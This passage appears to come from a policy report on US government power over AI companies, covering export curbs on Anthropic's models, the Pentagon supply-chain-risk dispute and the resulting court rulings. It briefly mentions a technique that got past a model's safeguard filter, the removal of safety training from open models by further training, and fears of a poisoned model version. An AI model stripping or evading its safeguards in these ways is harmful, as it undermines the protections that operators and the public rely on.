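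The government's best reply is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. If Fable told a foreign spy how to build a cyberweapon, Anthropic would have sent that information abroad, just as if an engineer had emailed it. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible for this reason, though he doubts that it justifies a ban on all foreign access. The government could also cite the risk that foreign rivals would copy the models by distillation, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. It notes that people can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

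Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a software company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the Commerce Department's powers.

**How did the restrictions end?** Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos again. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refused more harmless requests.

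According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and later models. The company itself promised officials early access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power for government research. Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years. No law required these promises, but Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them.

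The government has lifted the restrictions but could impose new ones. When the restrictions ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other organisations could use Mythos. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so a court had little reason to decide whether the order was lawful.

The episode is good evidence that the US government can stop a company from offering a model. That power would help in a restraint system, because a government could almost immediately enforce a promise not to release dangerous models. The letter worked only because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls. A similar letter to a company that had already published its weights would have achieved very little.

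An order like this could also damage a restraint system. If companies agreed to let foreign rivals inspect their models, Commerce could immediately bar the inspectors because they would be foreign nationals. China's government could similarly use travel approvals to stop Chinese companies from sending inspectors abroad.

### What can a company argue in court?

The best-known limit on presidential power over business comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to do this because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave it to him, and he returned the mills the same day.

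The case is strong evidence that American courts can protect a company, because it took less than two months and went against a president in wartime. Its main weakness as evidence today is that Congress has since passed many broad statutes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its will. A president today would rarely need to claim inherent power, as Truman did. He would cite the Defense Production Act or export law, and the argument would be about what those statutes mean.

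The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, including the freedom not to say things one doesn't believe. An AI company could argue that the way it trains a model to answer is speech, or that the government was punishing it for its opinions. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and four other groups supported Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon with a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). But the Supreme Court has never decided whether a model's answers are the company's speech. In 2010 it also upheld a ban on giving terrorist organisations advice, even for peaceful purposes, largely because it trusted officials' judgement about the danger.

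The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process usually requires the government to tell a company why it is taking its property and let it reply. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that even a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, should have seen the unclassified evidence before President Obama ordered it to sell its American wind farms. The government did not have to show Ralls the classified evidence, though, and most of the important evidence in a dispute about AI and foreign spies might be classified.

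The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts cancel agency decisions that are arbitrary or go beyond the law. It is often a company's most practical protection because the agency must give the court the records behind its decision. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) begins by describing the government's record as "slim". But the Act does not apply to decisions by the President, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from it. Anthropic would therefore have had to show that the June order broke the Constitution or plainly exceeded the department's powers, which is much harder than showing that officials had weak reasons.

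Judges are also reluctant to second-guess officials about national security. Judges often lack the expertise, and a mistake could cause serious harm. Sometimes the government can end a case by arguing that a trial would expose state secrets, as it did when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged surveillance under Section 702.

A company that is likely to win in court may still prefer to negotiate. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days without suing, and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer. The possibility of a lawsuit may have helped Anthropic, since any officials who doubted their legal authority had a reason to settle.

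### Pressure without an order

On the day Commerce partly relaxed its order to Anthropic, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release. The government had also approved the partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. There is no sign that OpenAI received an order, but its main rival had just lost two products overnight, so it would have been hard for OpenAI to regard the request as entirely voluntary. OpenAI may also have agreed that caution was sensible, and outsiders cannot tell whether pressure or agreement mattered more.

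As a large customer, the US government can put pressure on an AI company by ceasing to buy from it. In early 2026 the government stopped its own agencies from using Anthropic's products and also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, "even if unrelated to the military", in the words of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. A company can usually survive without government contracts, but it is much more vulnerable if its suppliers and other customers have to choose between it and the government.

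The US government has also begun to take shares in companies. On 7 August 2025 Trump publicly demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, resign over his ties to China. Two weeks later, after Tan had visited the White House, Intel agreed to give the government about 10 per cent of its shares. The government paid $8.9 billion for the shares, mostly with grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. Tan kept his job, and the government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

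The government has more formal control over US Steel. When a Japanese company bought the steelmaker in June 2025, the President received a golden share that lets him veto decisions such as moving its headquarters or closing some of its plants. This is more like the Chinese state's position in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary than an ordinary investment, though the President's veto is more explicit than the powers the Chinese state gets from holding one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Senators have tried to set some limits on the Pentagon's investments by proposing an oversight board and regular briefings to Congress (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

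Courts can restrain informal pressure, but only if someone sues and can prove it. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a New York official could not threaten insurers to make them drop the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. In another case that year, the court rejected a lawsuit over officials' requests that social media companies remove posts, because the plaintiffs could not show that the requests had caused them harm. If an AI company quietly does what officials ask, there will rarely be the evidence such a case needs.

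### Could the government order a company to retrain a model?

The Defense Production Act is the most likely basis for an order to retrain a model or remove its safeguards. There are serious legal arguments both for and against the view that the Act authorizes such an order.

The government would first rely on the Act's broad language, which covers services as well as goods and defines services to include any effort needed to develop or use a critical technology. AI companies regularly adapt models for customers, and retraining a model for the Pentagon could be described as more of the same work. The government could also point to March 2020, when Trump used the Act to order General Motors, a carmaker, to make ventilators for COVID-19 patients. This suggests that the Act does not limit a company to its usual products. But General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators and did not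 contest the order, which weakens the precedent.

A company could reply that the Act governs who gets its products first and does not let the government redesign them. It could cite the Commerce Department's regulations, which normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a customer that will not accept its regular terms of sale. A company that has never sold a model for attacking power grids could use the first exception, and one whose terms forbid such attacks could use the second. But the regulations also allow the department to override these exceptions. If it did, a court would have to decide whether the Act itself gives it that power.

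The company could also rely on the First Amendment. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not make a website designer create wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs. If training a model is similarly expressive, the government could not force a company to train one. But in 2006 the Court held that Congress could require law schools to admit military recruiters on equal terms, even though the schools objected to military policy, because the requirement governed their conduct rather than their speech. A judge who saw a model as a tool would probably follow the 2006 case.

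The strength of the government's case would depend largely on the safeguard. Fable's protections include filters, separate from the model, that block dangerous requests, and Anthropic could switch one off for a single customer without retraining the model. Anthropic also supplies Mythos, which has the same underlying model and fewer safeguards. The government could therefore argue that it was ordering an existing product. That argument would be much harder to make about a model that had learned in training to refuse, or about a weapon that did not exist yet.

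The Act probably lets the government demand priority access to a model that a company already sells. It might also let the government order a company to remove a filter. An order to train a new model against the company's will would have the weakest legal basis, and courts have recently been wary of presidents who claim sweeping new powers under old statutes. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law that did not mention tariffs.

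The government may not need the company to do the retraining. Researchers have removed much of the safety training from open models with a little further training, so officials who had a model's weights could hire someone else to retrain it. The Act's power to allocate materials might cover a copy of the weights, though the government would have to pay for it and the company would surely argue that weights are not a material. An AI company might therefore keep a promise to its rivals never to build a weapon, and the government might still turn its model into one. To prevent that, a restraint agreement would have to cover who may hold the weights as well as what the company may train.

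### American powers and Chinese duties

American law gives officials substantial power over AI companies even though they are private, and Section 702 can be almost as secretive as China's National Intelligence Law. The main difference is that American companies have more ways to contest an order after receiving it. Apple and Anthropic each publicly criticised an order on the day they received it, and Yahoo got a ruling from independent judges, though it lost. No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly criticised an intelligence request or obtained an independent court ruling on one.

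| Power or duty | Scope | Secrecy | Approval | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Section 702 | Communications of foreigners abroad; collection can run to March 2027 | Secret | A court approves the programme each year, but not each target | Challenge before the secret court |
| US: national security letters | Customer and billing records | The FBI can impose a gag | Senior FBI official | Court review of the demand and the gag |
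| US: All Writs Act | Help with an existing case or warrant | Public unless a judge seals it | Judge | Objection and appeal |
| US: Defense Production Act | Goods and services for national defence; retraining disputed | Only if the government classifies the work | President or a department | Lawsuit |
| US: export controls | Transfers to foreigners; access to models disputed | Letters unpublished, but Anthropic disclosed its own | Commerce Department | Licence, negotiation or a narrow lawsuit |
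| China: National Intelligence Law | Any "necessary" support for intelligence work | The company must keep it secret | The agency itself | Complaint to an authority; no known lawsuit |
| China: Data Security Law | Data for national security or criminal investigations | Secret if it involves intelligence work | Police or state security agencies | No known court challenge |
| China: AI registration and export rules | Public chatbots and transfers of listed technology | Rules are public; talks with officials usually are not | Internet regulator or commerce ministry | Mostly negotiation |

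## On what terms do American AI companies work for the military, and can they refuse?

American AI companies supply the Pentagon under contract, and most of the leading ones now let it use their models for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused that term in February 2026, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one, lost in the other, and is still in business. The lawsuits put emails, memos and sworn statements from both sides on the public record, so outsiders know much more about this dispute than about most others between an AI company and its home state.

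### From Project Maven to "any lawful use"

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Several thousand employees signed a letter against it in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google decided not to renew its contract when it expired in 2019, and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon took the work to other suppliers, and Google later won other defence business. The refusal did Google little harm, because its part in the programme was small and replaceable. Google dropped its weapons promise in February 2025.

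By July 2025 the Pentagon had agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special government version since March 2025. Officials had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top secret clearance.

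On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. This term lets the Pentagon use a model for any legal purpose, without further limits from the supplier. xAI accepted it in February, before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic peaked.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI's published terms allow all lawful purposes. They bar the Pentagon from letting the models direct autonomous weapons on their own, but only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberately using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It said the contract locked in the relevant rules as they stood at signing, and that it would run the models on its own cloud with its own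 safety filters. Those filters could matter more than the contract's wording if the Pentagon lets OpenAI keep them. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, but he had an interest in criticizing it because Anthropic was losing the Pentagon as a customer and OpenAI, a rival, had just signed with it.

Google followed in April with a contract for classified work that, according to press reports, allows its models to be used for any lawful government purpose. It reportedly adds that the Pentagon should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Hundreds of Google employees had asked their managers to refuse classified work. A similar protest changed the company's policy in 2018, but this one did not.

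### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to remove all but two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses a target and attacks it without a human decision.

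Amodei explained his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "any lawful use" would permit some of the uses that worried him most. He objected to using Claude in weapons because it was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. That objection could disappear as the models improve, but the surveillance objection would last until Congress changed the law. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

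The restrictions left the Pentagon with a lot of freedom. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. If officials had asked Anthropic to build a model for attacking a foreign power grid, neither of its two exceptions would clearly have applied. Under a restraint agreement, a company would probably have to refuse much more than Anthropic did.

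### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

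Judge Rita Lin, who later heard one of the lawsuits, thought these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. An army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, so the threats are not strictly inconsistent, but it is hard to see why Hegseth would want to force Claude into military systems if he seriously expected Anthropic to sabotage it.

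Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

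Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department.

Federal agencies began to obey within hours, but the negotiations continued. In a four-page memo written on 2 March, Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

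### One supplier, two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Hegseth had used two statutes, and Congress had assigned review of one to a single appeals court, the D.C. Circuit in Washington. The table compares the statutes, which lawyers refer to by their section numbers in the US Code, using the text quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California and in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

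| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress wrote in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
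| What officials may do | Keep the supplier out of national security systems | Bar the supplier from an agency's contracts and from subcontracts for that agency |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin ruled the designation unlawful on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Both statutes require officials to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The government conceded that no statute supported the part of Hegseth's order that required every military contractor to boycott Anthropic, and it did not defend that part in court.

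### The August ruling for Anthropic

Judge Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. Five months later she ruled that all three were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

A company that claims retaliation under the First Amendment has to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win if it proves that it would have acted the same way anyway. Lin found evidence of motive in the officials' own words. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

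The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying anything in public. Lin rejected this because Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and approved it for more sensitive work, and she found no mention of a supply chain risk until the press reported the dispute. Her inference is reasonable, but the two years are weaker evidence than she suggests. The Pentagon began demanding the removal of every restriction only in autumn 2025, so the refusal and the publicity came close together. The breadth of the punishment is stronger evidence, because concern about sabotaged military software does not explain why the government's housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

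Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, and that arguing openly about a contract does not make a supplier an adversary. She also found that Michael had misunderstood the technology when he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, the model does not change, and the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. The government later dropped the claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

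The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. Lin ruled that the government had also violated the Fifth Amendment, because it gave Anthropic no chance to reply before acting and showed no emergency that would excuse the lack of notice.

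Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Under her ruling, the government can stop buying from a company that refuses its terms, but it cannot punish the company for explaining the refusal in public.

The government obeyed the judge's March order for more than five months while disputing the case. That is some evidence that a court can protect an AI company against a president who has attacked it by name. During the same months, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA were already deploying it, according to news reports.

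### The September ruling for the Pentagon

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But the judges did not want to manage the military's supply of AI while the United States was at war with Iran. They weighed this concern against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

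Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The outcome depended largely on the word "manipulate". Under section 4713, a supplier poses a risk if it might manipulate a product's design or operation and so "deny" the customer some of the product's functions. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority considered this manipulation because it stops the product from doing something the customer wants. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but it wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

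Anthropic made the same technical argument that had persuaded Lin, that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon will need new versions because it cannot rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". This is a fair point about influence over time, but it does less to explain why testing each version before use would not be enough.

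The majority and Lin also drew different conclusions from the same two incidents:

- In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin saw nothing sinister in this. The D.C. Circuit majority stressed that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".
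- In early 2026 an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports named the contractor as Palantir, a defence software company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop anything, but the majority thought the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

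The courts differed mostly because they were looking for different things. Lin looked for a reason to expect covert sabotage and found none. The majority used the broader definition in section 4713 and needed only a reasonable doubt about whether the product would do what the Pentagon asked.

The majority rejected the free speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting AI regulation. It also rejected the complaint about lack of notice. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind, so an earlier hearing would have made no difference. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than take less intrusive measures, and that he did not have to examine every contractor's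 use of Claude.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, and the two statutes are worded differently, so both courts can be right about the law. Their rulings are harder to reconcile on motive, because Lin thought the officials acted mainly out of anger at Anthropic's public criticism. But the courts were judging different measures, and officials may have excluded Claude from military systems because of the contract and ordered the wider ban because they were angry.

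### Judge Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Section 4713 lists "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" before "otherwise manipulate", and she read the last phrase in light of the first two, as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that the statute did not cover Anthropic because the company had been open about its restrictions. (The Clearinghouse summary mistakenly reports the opposite conclusion.) She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk a designation too.

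The wording of the law gives the majority's reading some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs in the list, and in 2018 it wrote "any person" where the earlier law had "an adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's statements describe a different kind of threat. The consequences also favour Henderson's reading, because AI developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests, and the majority's reading would let the Pentagon designate almost any of them. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

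On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, was among those who supported the request.

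The court had announced no decision on the request by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on. Meanwhile the section 4713 designation stays in force and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon.

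Its practical effect may be wider. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. A cautious contractor might stop just to avoid having to prove which of its projects used Claude. Hegseth could then get part of his boycott even though he has no legal power to order it.

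### Should a supplier have a say in military use?

The government's first argument is that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, while nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the government's side, makes the argument more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

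The best evidence for this concern is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. If that is accurate, a commander under attack might have had to wait for the company to respond. The government also had a practical reason to do more than end its own contract. Other suppliers build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon, so the Pentagon could stop buying directly from Anthropic and still depend on it.

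Anthropic replies that it only declined a contract term. It never claimed a right to sell Claude to the Pentagon on its own conditions, and it offered to help with the move to a competitor. Elected officials therefore still controlled military policy, while Anthropic could decide what it agreed to sell. Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already let officials deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael had not explained in his memo why those rules were inadequate.

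Anthropic has the stronger argument on the government-wide ban and the boycott, because the Pentagon needed neither to get an AI model on the terms it wanted. The exclusion from military contracts is harder to judge. The Pentagon has good reason to want software that does what its commanders ask, but a narrower order covering only contractors' military work might have met that need without calling Anthropic a security risk.

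The reply also depends on the Pentagon having other suppliers. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the government from doing anything, because xAI and OpenAI had accepted "any lawful use" by the end of February. If every leading company refused the same use, as a restraint agreement might require, they would in effect be deciding what the American military could do with advanced AI. The government's democratic objection would be much stronger in that case, unless elected officials had approved the agreement.

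### What the refusal cost

Anthropic held to its position, criticised the government publicly and won a ruling against it, and its managers kept their jobs. By those standards, the company was able to refuse.

Refusing could have cost Anthropic far more than the lost Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

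Lin's March order came four weeks after the ban and prevented much of this damage. The government later argued that Anthropic could not have suffered much, because its revenue and valuation had risen. Lin replied that this growth came after she had suspended the measures. It is therefore unclear how well Anthropic, or a smaller company, would have coped without a court's protection. The export order of June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models off the market, which showed that the government could still hurt the company in other ways.

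The other companies' acceptance of "any lawful use" doesn't clearly show how independent they are. xAI agreed before the ban, so fear of the ban cannot explain its decision. OpenAI and Google signed after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. They may have feared the same treatment, but they may also have thought the terms acceptable or wanted the business. Some of their employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

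The September ruling could make it riskier to keep a promise to a foreign rival. Suppose the company in San Francisco sells its general model to the Pentagon, and has trained it to refuse to attack power grids because of an agreement with the company in Hangzhou. Under the majority's reading of "manipulate", the Pentagon could designate the San Francisco company for that refusal, whatever the company's reasons. Officials could probably also portray a promise to a Chinese company as a security risk more easily than a policy the American company had adopted on its own. A company that sold nothing to the military or its contractors would have less to lose, but it would give up a large customer to its competitors.

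### What Anthropic could not prevent

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California calls "a purely contractual limit". The government version of Claude records risk scores for users' requests, but the system cannot block a request, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or what the Pentagon asks Claude. If an officer had used Claude to search through millions of Americans' messages in 2025, Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone had told the company.

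Lin relied on this to show that Anthropic could not interfere with military operations. It also means that foreign companies could not have relied on Anthropic to keep Claude out of a particular military use. Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract, and it could sue over a breach of the old one if it learned of the breach. Even after it refused, Trump and Hegseth expected it to continue supplying Claude for up to six months.

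A company that wanted stronger control could run its models on its own computers, as OpenAI says it does, and monitor how the Pentagon uses them. The Pentagon would have to agree, and it might not for its most secret work. The company could instead train the model to refuse prohibited uses. That would make the limit harder for a customer to ignore, but the D.C. Circuit majority counted such training as manipulation.

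## How do courts and trade authorities decide whether a company is separate from its state?

For decades, trade officials, competition regulators and judges have had to decide whether companies are separate from their governments in order to set import duties, review mergers or find assets to pay debts. Their tests weren't designed to show whether a company could keep a promise about AI, but the people who apply them also have little evidence from inside the companies they judge. The US Commerce Department presumes that the Chinese state controls a Chinese exporter until the exporter proves otherwise, whereas American courts presume that a company is separate from a foreign government even if that government owns it outright.

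### The separate-rate test

Anti-dumping duties are extra taxes on imports that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices. The US Commerce Department normally calculates a rate for each exporter it examines. For China and other countries that it classes as non-market economies, it presumes that the government controls every exporter, so it assigns them all a single rate. An exporter can get its own rate by showing that its export activities are independent of the government in law and in fact (Commerce Department, 2013).

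Commerce developed the test in the early 1990s, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, approved the presumption of state control in 1997. The Commerce Department's *Regulations Enhancing the Administration of the Antidumping and Countervailing Duty Trade Remedy* (2024) turned the practice into a formal rule. Under the current text, the eCFR's *Rates for entities exporting merchandise from nonmarket economies in antidumping proceedings*, an exporter has to pass three stages:

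1. *Ownership.* A company with a majority state owner cannot get a separate rate. A company with a smaller state shareholder fails if the state also has disproportionate influence, a veto over business decisions, or officials or their relatives in posts that can influence those decisions.
2. *Control in law.* Commerce looks for any legal requirement to have officials among the company's managers or directors, and for restrictive conditions on its business and export licences.
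3. *Control in fact.* Commerce asks whether officials set or approve export prices, whether the company can sign contracts and choose managers without them, and whether it keeps its export earnings and decides how to use its profits.

A company could fail the first stage because of a golden share alone. ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary would fail if its state-appointed director can influence business decisions, even though the state shareholder owns only 1 per cent.

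Some Chinese companies do prove their independence to the U.S. Commerce Department. In a tyre case before the U.S. Court of International Trade, Commerce accepted that Xugong had done so. Two other tyre makers, Guizhou Tyre and Aeolus, failed and received the China-wide rate of 105.31 per cent. Commerce also refused a separate rate to Caseamex, a Vietnamese fish exporter with a minority government shareholder, but the same court ordered it to reconsider. Commerce then granted the rate "under protest" because it had no further evidence.

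The test covers only a company's exports, not its whole relationship with the state. A tyre maker could set its own prices and choose its own managers, and still give the police any records they wanted. According to Trade Law Daily (2023), when one company challenged the test, Judge Timothy Stanceu found nothing in the statute or regulations that made it unreasonable, but that finding does not show that the test measures independence well.

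### Subsidies, debts, mergers and state responsibility

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a different test for subsidies. Its rules cover financial help from a government or a "public body", so it matters whether a state-owned steelmaker that sells cheap steel to a pipe factory is a public body. The United States argued that majority state ownership was enough, but in 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. State ownership and signs of meaningful government control can both be part of the evidence. The Appellate Body still accepted that China's state-owned commercial banks were public bodies, because there was evidence that they carried out government policy in their lending.

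American courts use the *Bancec* rule when someone wants a state-owned company to pay its government's debts. The name comes from a Cuban state bank that sued an American bank, now Citibank, over a payment for sugar. Cuba had seized Citibank's Cuban branches, and Citibank wanted to subtract their value from what it owed. In 1983 the Supreme Court said that judges should presume a state-owned company with its own legal identity to be separate from the state. There are two exceptions:

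- The government controls the company so extensively that the company is its agent.
- Treating the two as separate would cause fraud or injustice.

Citibank won under the second exception because Cuba had dissolved Bancec and would otherwise have collected the money without being held liable for seizing Citibank's branches. The first exception is hard to meet, but in 2019 a federal appeals court found that Venezuela controlled its state oil company so closely that a Canadian mining company could pursue the oil company's American assets for a debt Venezuela owed.

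Under European Union merger law, the European Commission considers whether a state-owned company has an "independent power of decision". If it does not, the Commission counts it together with other companies under the same control, which can make a merger large enough to need EU approval. In 2016 the Commission reviewed a plan by the French company EDF and China's state-owned CGN to build nuclear power stations in Britain. It decided that CGN was not independent of the agency that manages the central government's companies, partly because that agency could influence major investments and get state-owned energy companies to coordinate. The Commission did not need to prove that the agency had dictated this deal.

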